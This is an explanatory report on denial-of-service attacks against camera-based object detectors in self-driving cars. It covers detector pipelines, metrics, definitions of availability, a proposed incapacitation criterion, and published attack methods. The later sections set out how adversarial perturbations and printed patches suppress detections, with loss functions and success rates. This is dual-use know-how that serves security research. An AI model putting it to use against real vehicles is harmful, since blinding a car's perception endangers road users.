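# Denial-of-service attacks on perception models in autonomous driving: what it means for a detector to be incapacitated and how it is measured

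## How does a self-driving car detect objects, and what can an attacker change?

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to those who depend on it, for example by sending a web server more requests than it can answer. A self-driving car's perception model can fail in a similar way. This model is a neural network, or often several, that turns sensor readings into a list of the objects around the vehicle. If the list stays empty, fills up with objects that do not exist, or arrives too late to act on, the rest of the car cannot use it to drive. Much of the research concerns cameras, which are cheap and common, and an attacker can change what they record by placing something in front of them.

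### From image to object list

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divides the driving software into perception, planning and control. Perception produces a list of the objects around the car, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in the object list can affect the car's braking.

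The software resizes each frame from a forward-facing camera, often to 640 × 640 pixels, and passes it through the detector. The best-known real-time detectors belong to the YOLO family ("you only look once"). Detectors of this type lay a grid over the image and predict boxes for every cell (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021, *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*). At 640 × 640, a recent YOLO model has 8,400 prediction slots, one for each cell of an 80 × 80, a 40 × 40 and a 20 × 20 grid. Each slot yields a candidate box with a position, a size, an object class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

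The detector produces 8,400 candidate boxes whether the road is empty or the junction is crowded, but their scores differ. It then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) set this threshold at 0.25 in *TrackFlood*, a study of attacks that slow perception down. There is no single correct value. In *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) got the best benchmark accuracy from one YOLO model with a threshold of only 0.001, and they warn that a badly chosen threshold produces many false detections or many misses. The threshold is a convenient target for an attacker, who can create a false object by raising an existing candidate's score above it, or hide a real object by pushing scores below it.

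### Removing the duplicates

Several slots usually detect the same car because of how engineers train these networks. *YOLOv10* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual scheme, in which each real object in a training image counts as the right answer for several slots. This gives the network more to learn from, but it also produces a cluster of near-identical boxes around every object.

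To clear the clusters, the software needs a measure of how far two boxes coincide. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses it to pick one box per cluster. Suppose two cars stand partly side by side in the image, and four candidate boxes have passed the confidence threshold. All four have the class "car", measure 100 by 100 pixels, and have their top edges level.

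| Box | Left and right edge (pixels) | Score | IoU with A | IoU with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100–200 | 0.90 | – | 0.25 |
| B | 110–210 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| C | 160–260 | 0.70 | 0.25 | – |
| D | 170–270 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Boxes A and B, for instance, share a strip 90 pixels wide, or 9,000 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 9,000 = 11,000, which gives an IoU of 0.82. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, the standard "greedy" version of NMS runs as follows:

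1. Box A has the highest score, so it goes into the output.
2. Box B overlaps A by more than 0.5 and goes. C and D stay.
3. Of the boxes left, C has the highest score, so it goes into the output.
4. D overlaps C by more than 0.5 and goes. No boxes remain.

The output is A and C, one box per car. The software runs this procedure separately for each class, and the running time depends mainly on how many boxes go into the procedure.

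NMS can delete a real object that stands close to another. If C moves left to span 125 to 225, its IoU with A rises to 0.6, and step 2 deletes a real car. *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) proposes lowering the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. In the simplest version, C's score would drop from 0.70 to 0.70 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.28, still just above a threshold of 0.25. NMS also removes only duplicate boxes, not false ones, a limitation that *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) lists and that matters more for denial-of-service attacks. A confident false box on an empty stretch of road overlaps no other box, so NMS keeps it.

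Newer detectors skip NMS. Wang and colleagues added a second output branch to YOLOv10, trained to give only one prediction per object, and the detector uses only that branch at run time. RT-DETR, by Zhao and colleagues, refines a fixed set of candidates instead of predicting over a dense grid. The version that Gu and colleagues tested has 300 candidates. YOLO26 follows YOLOv10's approach and outputs at most 300 detections per image. But a detector's name isn't enough to tell whether a given car runs NMS. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the model keeps an optional branch that outputs all 8,400 candidates and uses ordinary NMS. This branch is usually slightly more accurate, and some hardware runtimes fall back to it automatically because they lack an operation that the NMS-free branch needs.

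### Tracker and planner

The list of boxes for one frame does not link a car to the same car in the previous frame, so it cannot give the car's speed or direction of travel. The tracker makes that link and supplies both. In the common design that Gu and colleagues describe, the tracker first predicts where each known object (each "track") should now be, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a motion forecast with new measurements. It then pairs the new detections with the predicted positions, which takes more work as the number of either grows. It updates the paired tracks, can start new tracks from unpaired detections, and deletes tracks that stay unseen for long enough.

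In the settings that Gu and colleagues used, the tracker deleted an object's track after 30 frames without a detection, or one second of video at 30 frames per second. A detector can therefore miss a pedestrian for a frame or two without the system losing the track. The same delay can also preserve a false object's track after the frame that produced it has passed. The planner receives the tracks, forecasts where the objects will go, and plots a path around them.

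### Hits, false alarms and misses

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones, called the "ground truth". A reported box usually counts as a match if the classes agree and the intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.5, as for example in Supervisely's *Object Detection* documentation. A reported box is a true positive if it has a match and a false positive if it doesn't. A real object that no reported box matches is a false negative.

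In a hypothetical street scene with ten objects (five cars, four pedestrians and a cyclist), a detector outputs eight boxes. Four correctly identify cars and two correctly identify pedestrians, giving six true positives. The other two are false positives because they label the cyclist and a litter bin as pedestrians. The four false negatives are one car, two pedestrians and the cyclist, who counts as missed because the label was wrong.

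Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, here 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, here 6/10 = 0.60. Raising the confidence threshold usually trades recall for precision, since it removes weak boxes whether they are right or wrong. (Average precision, the score in most benchmark tables, condenses the whole trade-off into one number.)

Deleting all eight boxes reduces recall to zero and leaves precision undefined, because it becomes 0/0. Adding 92 invented boxes lowers precision to 6/100 but leaves recall at 0.60, so someone who looked only at recall would not notice them. Neither metric accounts for delay, so a perfect list that arrives two seconds late scores the same as one that arrives at once.

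### The deadline

A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues use that interval as their deadline, the latest moment at which an output is still useful. This is a natural choice because a system that regularly takes longer must either skip frames or fall steadily behind. At 40 milliseconds per frame without skipping, it is 200 milliseconds behind after the first 30 frames. But the deadline is a convention, and the delay a planner can tolerate depends on the car's speed and what lies ahead.

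A delay can be expressed as the distance the car travels during it. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a car covers about 0.8 metres in 33 milliseconds, 2.5 metres in 100 milliseconds and 12.5 metres in 500 milliseconds. An object list that is 500 milliseconds old describes the road as it was when the car was 12.5 metres further back.

### How an attacker builds a disturbance

The image itself is the simplest thing for a researcher to change. An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of small changes to pixel values, computed to make the network's output wrong while the picture looks much the same to a person. Gu and colleagues use a common limit of 8/255, which means that each colour channel of each pixel can change by at most eight levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

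Finding the pattern is training turned around. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ is from the right answer $y$ for an image $x$. In training, engineers adjust $\theta$ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large, within the set $S$ of permitted changes:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

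*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) states the problem this way. The standard method for solving it is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, moves each value one small step in the direction that raises it, pulls any value that has left the budget back to the limit, and repeats. With a budget of eight levels and steps of two, a pixel value of 120 could rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128, but no further. Mądry and colleagues restarted the method from 100,000 random points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that the method rarely misses a much more damaging change. They tested small image classifiers, and the final losses may well vary more for a detector with thousands of outputs.

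To attack a detector, the attacker also has to choose a quantity to optimize. The number of boxes above the confidence threshold has no useful gradient, because it stays flat and then jumps by one. Gu and colleagues instead sum a smooth function of each candidate's score. The function is near 0 for scores well below 0.25 and near 1 for scores well above it, and it rises steeply in between, so a score of 0.24 contributes 0.38 and a score of 0.26 contributes 0.62. The sum roughly tracks the number of surviving boxes. Increasing it floods the detector's output with boxes, while decreasing it would remove them all.

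Computing a new pattern for every frame takes dozens of such steps (Gu and colleagues used 40 for the YOLO models), which is hard to finish in 33 milliseconds. To avoid this problem, an attacker can use a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern computed in advance by averaging over many recorded frames and applied unchanged to each new camera frame. It is generally weaker than a pattern computed for a specific frame but far more practical.

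A patch works under a different limit. It covers only part of the image, but inside that part the attacker may do anything. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained theirs to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size, and $\hat{y}$ is the class that the attacker wants. Because the average runs over many images, places and transformations, the finished patch does not depend on any particular scene. It is also plainly visible. Brown and colleagues argue that this need not trouble an attacker, since many systems act on images that no person ever checks, and a driving system is surely one of them. They expected, however, that a patch shown to an object detector would register as one false object and leave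 the rest of the image alone. If that were always so, a patch could create a phantom but could not deny service.

### What the attacker knows, and how the change reaches the camera

The method above uses gradients, and computing them requires the network's parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about these. They can send the model many inputs and learn from its outputs, or build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and hope the result transfers to the real target. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. NIST studies white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case. Such tests don't show how likely an attack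 is on a particular car, and full knowledge of proprietary driving software is a strong assumption.

It also matters how a study delivers its attack. In a digital attack, the researcher edits the frame after the camera has recorded it. Gu and colleagues do this, but leave the grey padding around the resized image untouched because nobody outside the car could alter it. A real attacker would need access to the data between camera and detector to edit frames this way, and with that access could simply blank the picture. Digital experiments are therefore more useful for measuring how much harm image content alone can do than for representing a real attack.

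A pattern designed on a computer is weaker in a physical attack because printing shifts its colours, the camera's angle distorts its shape, and daylight changes its brightness and contrast (*The Outline of Deception*, 2025). Attackers usually compensate with expectation over transformation, which means optimising the pattern over many randomly altered copies, as Brown and colleagues did. How well this works depends on the range of alterations. *The Outline of Deception*, which concerns traffic signs, varies rotation by up to 15 degrees either way, brightness by 20 per cent and size by 10 per cent. A sign grows sixfold in the image as a car approaches from 60 metres to 10, so unless the software crops and rescales the sign first, most of the approach lies outside that size range.

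Attacks that use lasers, sound or electromagnetic interference fit neither description. Khan and colleagues count them as a separate attack surface because they act on the sensor without changing the objects in the scene.

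## When does a perception model count as being denied service?

Security researchers use "denial of service" for both a method and a result. The method is to use up a resource until too little remains for legitimate users. The result is that the victim can no longer do its job, however the attacker caused this. For a web server the two usually occur together, but for a car's detector one can occur without the other. For example, a pattern that makes every pedestrian vanish from the object list doesn't use up any resource, but the planner no longer has the information it needs to avoid those pedestrians.

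### Exhaustion and useful work

The narrow definition appears in an incident handling guide from the US standards agency, which Bletsch (2020) quotes to students at Duke University in *Denial of Service Attacks*. It defines denial of service as an action that prevents or impairs authorised use "by exhausting resources" such as processors, memory, bandwidth and disk space. A definition this narrow is useful because it suggests defences. If the problem is volume, the operator can limit request rates, filter traffic or buy more capacity.

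Latency attacks, which delay a perception model by making it do more work per frame, fit this definition with one adjustment. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the attacker exhausts computing time with a single ordinary-looking input, so filters on request rate or message size don't stop it. They compare it to a hash-collision attack, in which someone chooses inputs that make a data structure run at its slowest. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University lists such algorithmic attacks as a way of denying service separate from plain resource exhaustion.

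In network security, though, denial of service has always covered more than resource exhaustion. CERT (1997), a computer emergency response centre, named three basic types of attack: consuming scarce resources, altering configuration information and physically destroying equipment. *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley, 2006) defines the attack by its aim of preventing the victim "from doing useful work". NIST's glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* also covers delaying time-critical operations, where "time-critical" can mean milliseconds or hours depending on the service. IADC Lexicon's *denial of service* reproduces the definition closest to the case of a car, which comes from an industrial control standard. According to its note, the term can refer in control systems to the loss of a process function, not just of data communications. On that reading, a pump that no longer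 responds counts as a denial of service even if the network still works.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

In machine learning, the usual distinction is between integrity (whether an output is correct) and availability (whether a usable output arrives when needed). In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with the ability of "other users or processes to obtain timely and reliable access" to a model's services. An integrity violation makes the model misperform and produce the predictions the attacker wants. Attacks that raise running time or energy use count as availability attacks, while evasion, which changes an input to alter the prediction, counts as an integrity attack. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, by Muller, Song and colleagues, makes the same division and presents DetStorm, an attack that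 slows a detector with projected patterns.

This definition works well for a slow detector and less well for a blind one. The planner is surely a "process", and a detector that reports an empty road in heavy traffic hardly gives it reliable access to perception. But the taxonomy classifies the attack that blinds the detector as evasion, and therefore as an integrity violation. NIST does, however, allow poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, to count as an availability attack, even though such poisoning typically makes the trained model wrong on most inputs without making it slower. So when a detector misses almost everything, the taxonomy counts this as a loss of availability if the attacker corrupted the training data, but as a loss of integrity if the attacker put up a poster.

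An older usage assigns the words "integrity" and "availability" differently. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) was written with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind, where a "positive" is an item that the filter judges malicious. An integrity attack gets spam through as a false negative. An availability attack causes denial of service, "usually via false positives", because the filter blocks legitimate mail. In driving, a flood of false obstacles would then be an availability attack, since it blocks a free lane, and erasing real obstacles would be an integrity attack. The analogy is loose, because the recipient loses a blocked email, while a false car in a field beside the road has very little effect on the planner.

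In fault-tolerant computing, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as readiness for correct service, and an outage as any period of incorrect service, including no service at all. It defines integrity as the absence of improper alterations to the system. A roadside poster that blinds a detector alters nothing inside the car, so by these definitions the detector loses its availability but keeps its integrity, which is the reverse of the result under the machine-learning taxonomy.

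| Effect on the detector | Exhausts a resource? | Availability attack in the 2025 taxonomy? | Outage in fault-tolerant engineering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses nearly all real objects | No | No, if the attacker changed only the input | Yes |
| Reports many false objects | Only if they slow it down | Only if they slow it down | Yes |
| Delivers a correct list too late because of extra work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
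| Misses one pedestrian | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the most useful starting point for driving because it concerns what the planner receives, but taken literally it is far too strict. Even a good detector misses distant cars and sometimes mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian, so a car's perception would be in outage for much of any journey. Avižienis and colleagues allow for some failures elsewhere, when they describe dependability as avoiding failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Applying that description to a detector requires numerical limits on how frequent and how severe its failures can be.

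### The label in perception research

Research on vehicle perception mostly defines denial of service by how the attack works. Khan and colleagues sort attacks into six classes and reserve "denial of service" for attacks that overload the system. Their examples are blinding a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) with intense light or electromagnetic interference, and adding boxes to a tracker so that processing takes longer. Only three of their 48 studies carry the label, and two of those target processing time. They also write that such attacks often cause objects to be hidden, invented or misclassified, which a sticker can do too. Their terms for these effects describe single objects, such as a hiding attack that makes a traffic sign disappear. They have no separate term for removing every object from the detector's output.

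Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used the term much more loosely in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They designed stickers that make the detector YOLO v2 report stop signs where none exist, and suggested using them for denial-of-service attacks on road-sign detectors. YOLO v2 gives each box a confidence that it contains any object, and a probability for each class. The software keeps the box if the product of the two exceeds a threshold (0.1 in this study). The optimisation therefore raises the box confidence above 0.2 first, and then raises the probability of "stop sign". Once that probability passes 0.5, the product exceeds 0.1 and the software keeps the phantom (a single false detection caused by an attack).

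Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (about 3 metres). YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary. They had spent much less time on these stickers than on a companion attack that hides a real stop sign, and the success rate varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement.

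They don't say what service the stickers would deny. Presumably, a detector that reports stop signs on every wall either gives output that nobody can act on or makes the car keep stopping. The stickers behaved much as Brown and colleagues had expected of patches, with four stickers and four phantom objects in one sample frame. Four false objects would not come close to swamping a detector, and its output could still include any real stop sign in view.

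### Spoiling the whole list

The object list can become useless to the planner in three ways. Suppression makes the detector miss most or all of the real objects in view. A false-positive flood makes it report, or process internally, large numbers of objects that do not exist. Lateness means the list arrives after the planner needed it, though in principle its contents are unchanged. A flood often causes lateness too, because the extra boxes take time to process even if a later stage removes them before they reach the planner. Gu and colleagues note in their latency survey that latency attacks often leave the prediction unchanged by design, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy may not detect them.

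Attacks on one chosen object work differently. In *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on LiDAR, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) say that attackers usually aim to erase an obstacle so that the car drives into it, or to insert one so that the car brakes hard or changes lane. In both cases, the attacker benefits if the rest of the list of detected objects stays believable, because the car has to keep acting on it.

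A denial-of-service attack corrupts most of the detector's list of objects, and the attacker has no particular object in mind and need not know what will be in view. The attack also has to last for a stretch of driving, whereas a targeted attack may only need to hide a pedestrian for the final second before a crossing. Even so, hiding one child can do more harm than disabling the detector of a car on an empty street. Barreno and colleagues treat targeted and indiscriminate attacks as two ends of a spectrum, and a pattern that hides every pedestrian but no cars would lie somewhere in the middle. They treat availability as a separate question, so they still count blocking one particular email as a denial of service. This report chooses to count only attacks without a specific target, because a detector with one false entry in its list still works.

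### A working criterion

The criterion below is this report's own synthesis, not a published standard. Its distinction between failures of content and failures of timing comes from Avižienis and colleagues, as does the idea that the severity of lost availability depends on how long the outage lasts.

For each camera frame $t$, let $R_t$ be the recall on the objects that matter, $F_t$ the number of false obstacles in the planned path, and $T_t$ the age of the output when the planner uses it, counted from the moment the camera took the image. The frame is usable if

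$$R_t \ge r, \quad F_t \le k \quad \text{and} \quad T_t \le D.$$

The perception model is incapacitated when $n$ frames in a row are unusable.

An object is relevant if the car could hit it, or if it could enter the car's path, before the car could stop. A parked car behind a fence doesn't count, and neither does a false box in the sky. Suppose $r = 0.8$, $k = 1$, $D = 100$ milliseconds and $n = 7$. A frame in which the detector reports nine out of ten relevant objects and one false obstacle, 60 milliseconds after the image, is usable. If the detector reports nothing for three frames and then reports late for the next four, it is incapacitated, because the frames need not all fail for the same reason.

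When no relevant object is in view, recall is 0/0, and the only sensible convention is to treat the definition's condition as met. A completely blind detector then passes every frame until a relevant object appears. Experiments that apply the criterion should therefore use scenes with traffic.

The rule about consecutive frames is the part most open to dispute. One usable frame restarts the count, so an attacker who spoils six frames in every seven never satisfies it. In the companion attack by Eykholt and colleagues, a printed poster hid a stop sign in 85.6 per cent of indoor frames. If each frame failed independently at that rate, all seven frames in a given run would fail only about one time in three. Failures in video probably cluster, which would make long runs more common. Eykholt and colleagues also remark that a real system would generally act on a majority of predictions and not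 on a few frames. For such a planner, "at least $m$ of the last $n$ frames" would be a better rule. The consecutive rule, however, converts directly into distance travelled.

### Why the limits depend on speed and fallback

Suppose a car drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle that its detector can first report at distance $s$. The car brakes at a constant rate $a$, which takes a distance of $v^2/2a$. Now let $n$ frames be unusable just as the obstacle comes into range, at $f$ frames per second, and let the first good output be $D$ old when the planner receives it. The car stops in time only if

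$$v\left(\frac{n}{f} + D\right) + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le s.$$

The table uses a detection distance of 60 metres, firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, 30 frames per second and a $D$ of 100 milliseconds.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time before braking must start | Frames the car can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.3 m | 5.17 s | 152 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 1.33 s | 37 |
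| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 52.1 m | 0.32 s | 6 |

Increasing speed from 36 to 90 km/h cuts the longest safe blackout from about five seconds to a fifth of a second. The real margins are smaller because this calculation leaves out the planner's computing time and the brakes' response time. The tracker can partly compensate for missing detections of objects it was already tracking, but it can't help with a pedestrian who steps out during the blackout.

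The deadline $D$ and the run length $n$ share a time budget. *TrackFlood* sets its deadline at 33 milliseconds, while Muller and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as an acceptable end-to-end latency for an autonomous vehicle. With the shorter deadline, the car could lose two more frames at any of these speeds, but more frames would count as late.

The fallback, meaning what the vehicle does when perception fails, also takes time. If the car hands over to a driver who takes several seconds to react, those seconds count against the same time budget. At 25 metres per second, no value of $n$ leaves enough time for the driver to react. Such a car needs a longer detection range, a lower speed, or a fallback that works without a human.

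The two limits on content, $r$ and $k$, depend on the rest of the vehicle. If radar also detects the vehicles ahead, the car can tolerate lower recall from the camera. If the planner brakes hard for anything in its path, even one false obstacle is dangerous, more so on a motorway with traffic close behind than at walking pace. A planner that first checks the obstacle against a second sensor can tolerate several. Setting $k$ to zero would suit the planner that brakes hard, but then any phantom that lasted $n$ frames would count as incapacitation, and the definition would no longer distinguish a flood of false objects from a single one.

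Gu and colleagues take a similar view of delay in their survey. Researchers often report an amplification factor, which is resource use under attack divided by resource use on normal input. According to the survey, whether a given factor causes a failure depends on things such as the slack in the schedule, whether delays accumulate from frame to frame, and the fallback policy.

### Hard cases

A fully correct list that is 500 milliseconds old misses the deadline when the car is travelling at 25 metres per second. In a car park at 2 metres per second, the car moves only one metre in that time, and a sensible $D$ might well allow the same list. A planner that knows the list's age can project the objects forward. This works for a lorry moving at constant speed, but it cannot account for a child who came into view 200 milliseconds ago, because the child is not on the list.

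If a detector misses one pedestrian in a frame with ten relevant objects but is otherwise correct, recall is 0.9 and the frame counts as usable, even if the car is about to hit that pedestrian. The criterion measures the service as a whole, so a safety assessment has to check for this kind of failure separately. If the pedestrian is the only relevant object, however, recall is zero, and after $n$ such frames the model counts as incapacitated. With only one object in view, the output alone can't show whether the pedestrian is hidden or the detector is blinded. A tester can tell these cases apart by adding a second object to the scene, which a car on the road can't do.

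Low sun can wash out the image for several seconds without an attacker. If recall falls below $r$ for long enough, the model is incapacitated, because the criterion describes a state and not its cause. An attack also requires intent. Avižienis and colleagues class natural faults apart from malicious ones and reserve "attack" for a malicious fault from outside, and NIST requires deliberate interference. CERT's *Denial of Service Attacks* (1997) cautions that even outages resulting from malicious activity are not necessarily denial-of-service attacks. Researchers therefore need to count unusable runs on clean footage too. Otherwise they may attribute to an attack failures that the sun, rain or a weak detector would have produced anyway.

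A perception model is still incapacitated if the car detects the failure and comes to a safe stop. Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of a component as a fault in the larger system, which that system may or may not survive. They call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A car that pulls over keeps its passengers safe but stops providing transport, so the attacker has also denied service at the level of the vehicle, which may have been the whole aim. An attacker can also deny the vehicle's service while the detector stays within all its limits, by using one convincing phantom to make the planner stop needlessly.

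## How can an attacker make a detector miss everything in view?

To empty the object list, an attacker has to push the score of every candidate box below the confidence threshold. This goal is the same whatever the frame shows.

### Lowering every score

The most direct method reuses the loss function from the detector's own training. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe it for YOLOv3. This detector gives each candidate box an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object at all, as well as a probability for each class. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

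$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_{\text{noobj}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}$$

The first term is small when objectness is high on the candidates that match real objects, and the second is small when objectness is low on all the others. The last two measure errors in position and class. For a "vanishing" attack, Chow and colleagues leave the network unchanged and set the correct answer for the image to an empty list. No candidate then matches a real object, so three of the four terms are zero and the loss becomes

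$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vanish}}(x') = -\lambda_{\text{noobj}} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \log\left(1 - \hat{C}_i\right)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness of candidate $i$ in the altered image $x'$ and $S$ is the number of candidates. Leaving the constant aside, a candidate with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the sum and one with 0.1 adds only 0.11. The attacker reduces the sum with projected gradient descent, this time moving each pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss.

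Chow and colleagues allowed changes of about 8/255 per colour value and took ten steps per image. They tested YOLOv3 and SSD, another family of fast detectors, on VOC and COCO, two large collections of labelled everyday photographs. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision for each object class, in per cent.

| Detector and dataset | No attack | Pattern computed for each image | One universal pattern |
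|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (larger version), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3 (smaller version), VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 20.44 |
| SSD, 300-pixel input, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 31.80 |
| SSD, 512-pixel input, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3 (larger version), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 12.73 |

A pattern computed for a single image reduces YOLOv3's score to nearly zero, but computing it took 0.37 seconds, or about 11 frames of video at 30 frames per second. Applying the universal pattern took 0.00136 seconds after eight hours of preparation. Chow and colleagues call the universal version a black-box attack because it needs no access to the detector at run time. But they trained each pattern on the detector it was meant to attack, so the attack would be white-box under NIST's taxonomy.

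Researchers disagree about which score to lower. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) favours objectness because it dominates the decision on whether an object exists. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, also found in preliminary tests that it mattered most. They minimise

$$\sum_{l=1}^{3} \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathrm{ReLU}(O_{l,d})$$

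where $O_{l,d}$ is the objectness of candidate $d$ in output layer $l$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A candidate therefore stops contributing once its score drops below zero. If these are the network's raw outputs, as seems likely, zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which was also the confidence threshold in their experiments. Other attacks lower the class probability, or the product of the two scores. For a detector with no separate objectness score, the class scores are the obvious target.

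### Why a patch can erase objects it does not touch

A patch needs no access to the digital frame. It can do more than add the single false object that Brown and colleagues expected, because of how a convolutional network combines pixels. Each layer computes a value from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, often 3 × 3 values. After two such layers a value depends on 5 × 5 pixels, after three on 7 × 7, and the area grows faster when the network reduces the resolution between layers. An output's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. *Adversarial Patches Exploiting Contextual Reasoning in Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) reports that in fast detectors such as YOLO, the receptive fields of the final layer span the whole image. A patch in one corner can therefore influence every candidate box.

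A large receptive field makes the influence possible, but the network must also have learned to use distant pixels. Training encourages this because context improves accuracy. For example, a grey shape on a road is more likely to be a car than the same shape in a kitchen. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, a patch in the corner of a street photograph changes an object's label from "car" to "dining table" with very high confidence.

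To measure the effect, Saha and colleagues trained a patch for each object class against YOLOv2. The patch measured 100 × 100 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, less than 6 per cent of the area, and was always in the top-left corner. They used only images in which no object of the chosen class touched the patch. They also ignored false detections at the patch, because these would have lowered the score even if the patch hid nothing. On unseen VOC images, average precision fell from 76.85 to 56.24 per cent across the classes. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79 to 30, while the score for dining tables barely changed. On KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, the score for cars fell from 59.0 to 31.8 and for people from 51.7 to 34.2. White patches and random noise had no comparable effect in a related test.

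The best evidence that context is responsible for the patch's effect comes from a modified detector. Saha and colleagues replaced the filters in the later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which can't mix neighbouring positions. The detector then scored 59.55 on clean images and 59.57 under attack, so the patch had no effect. But the change lowered clean accuracy by 17 points, so a detector without context would do about as badly on clean images as the original does under attack. A gentler method penalised the network during training for relying on pixels outside an object's box. It kept the clean score at 76.09 and raised the score under attack to 64.84.

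### One patch against the whole scene

In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) tried to suppress detections of every class at once. An earlier method, DPatch, trained a patch to make the detector output a single box around the patch. Lee and Kolter suspect that this worked poorly because detecting other objects as well as the patch adds little to the loss. They instead maximised the ordinary training loss for the real objects, which increases with each missed object. They placed their patch at random positions in COCO images and randomly varied its rotation and brightness. The patch was between 80 and 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel frame.

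| Confidence threshold | mAP of YOLOv3 without a patch | With DPatch | With Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

The paper's conclusion describes a fall in mAP from 55.4 to single digits, but the first figure was measured at the lowest threshold and the second at the highest. At matching thresholds, the patch reduced mAP by 75 to 82 per cent. The classes that matter most on the road kept the highest average precision, cars at the two lower thresholds and people at 0.5. The patch also attracted most of the high-scoring candidate boxes. Any false detections there would have lowered mAP too, so the figures may overstate how many objects disappeared.

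Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam running YOLOv3. It suppressed detections, including some of moving objects, but had less effect on objects farther away. The patch had to be larger to remove distant detections when it was at the side of the picture, and it did not remove those with high enough confidence. They give no success rates for this test.

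Pavlitskaya and colleagues repeated the idea with a more direct measure. For each image, they compared the number of detections with the adversarial patch, $n^{\text{adv}}$, to the number with a plain white patch in the same place, $n^{\text{white}}$:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n_i^{\text{adv}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right)$$

If the detector reports ten objects with the white patch and three with the adversarial one, the image scores 0.7. Comparing against a white patch keeps the score from counting objects that any piece of paper would cover.

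A patch trained at one fixed position removed 95 per cent of detections there, but only about 18 per cent when shifted by one pixel. Training at random positions raised the success rate to 72.1 per cent, and also varying the position within each batch of training images raised it to 73.5 per cent. Printed patches from these experiments did not push any detection below the threshold of 0.5. After random changes in colour, brightness, size and rotation were added to the training, success averaged 56.1 per cent.

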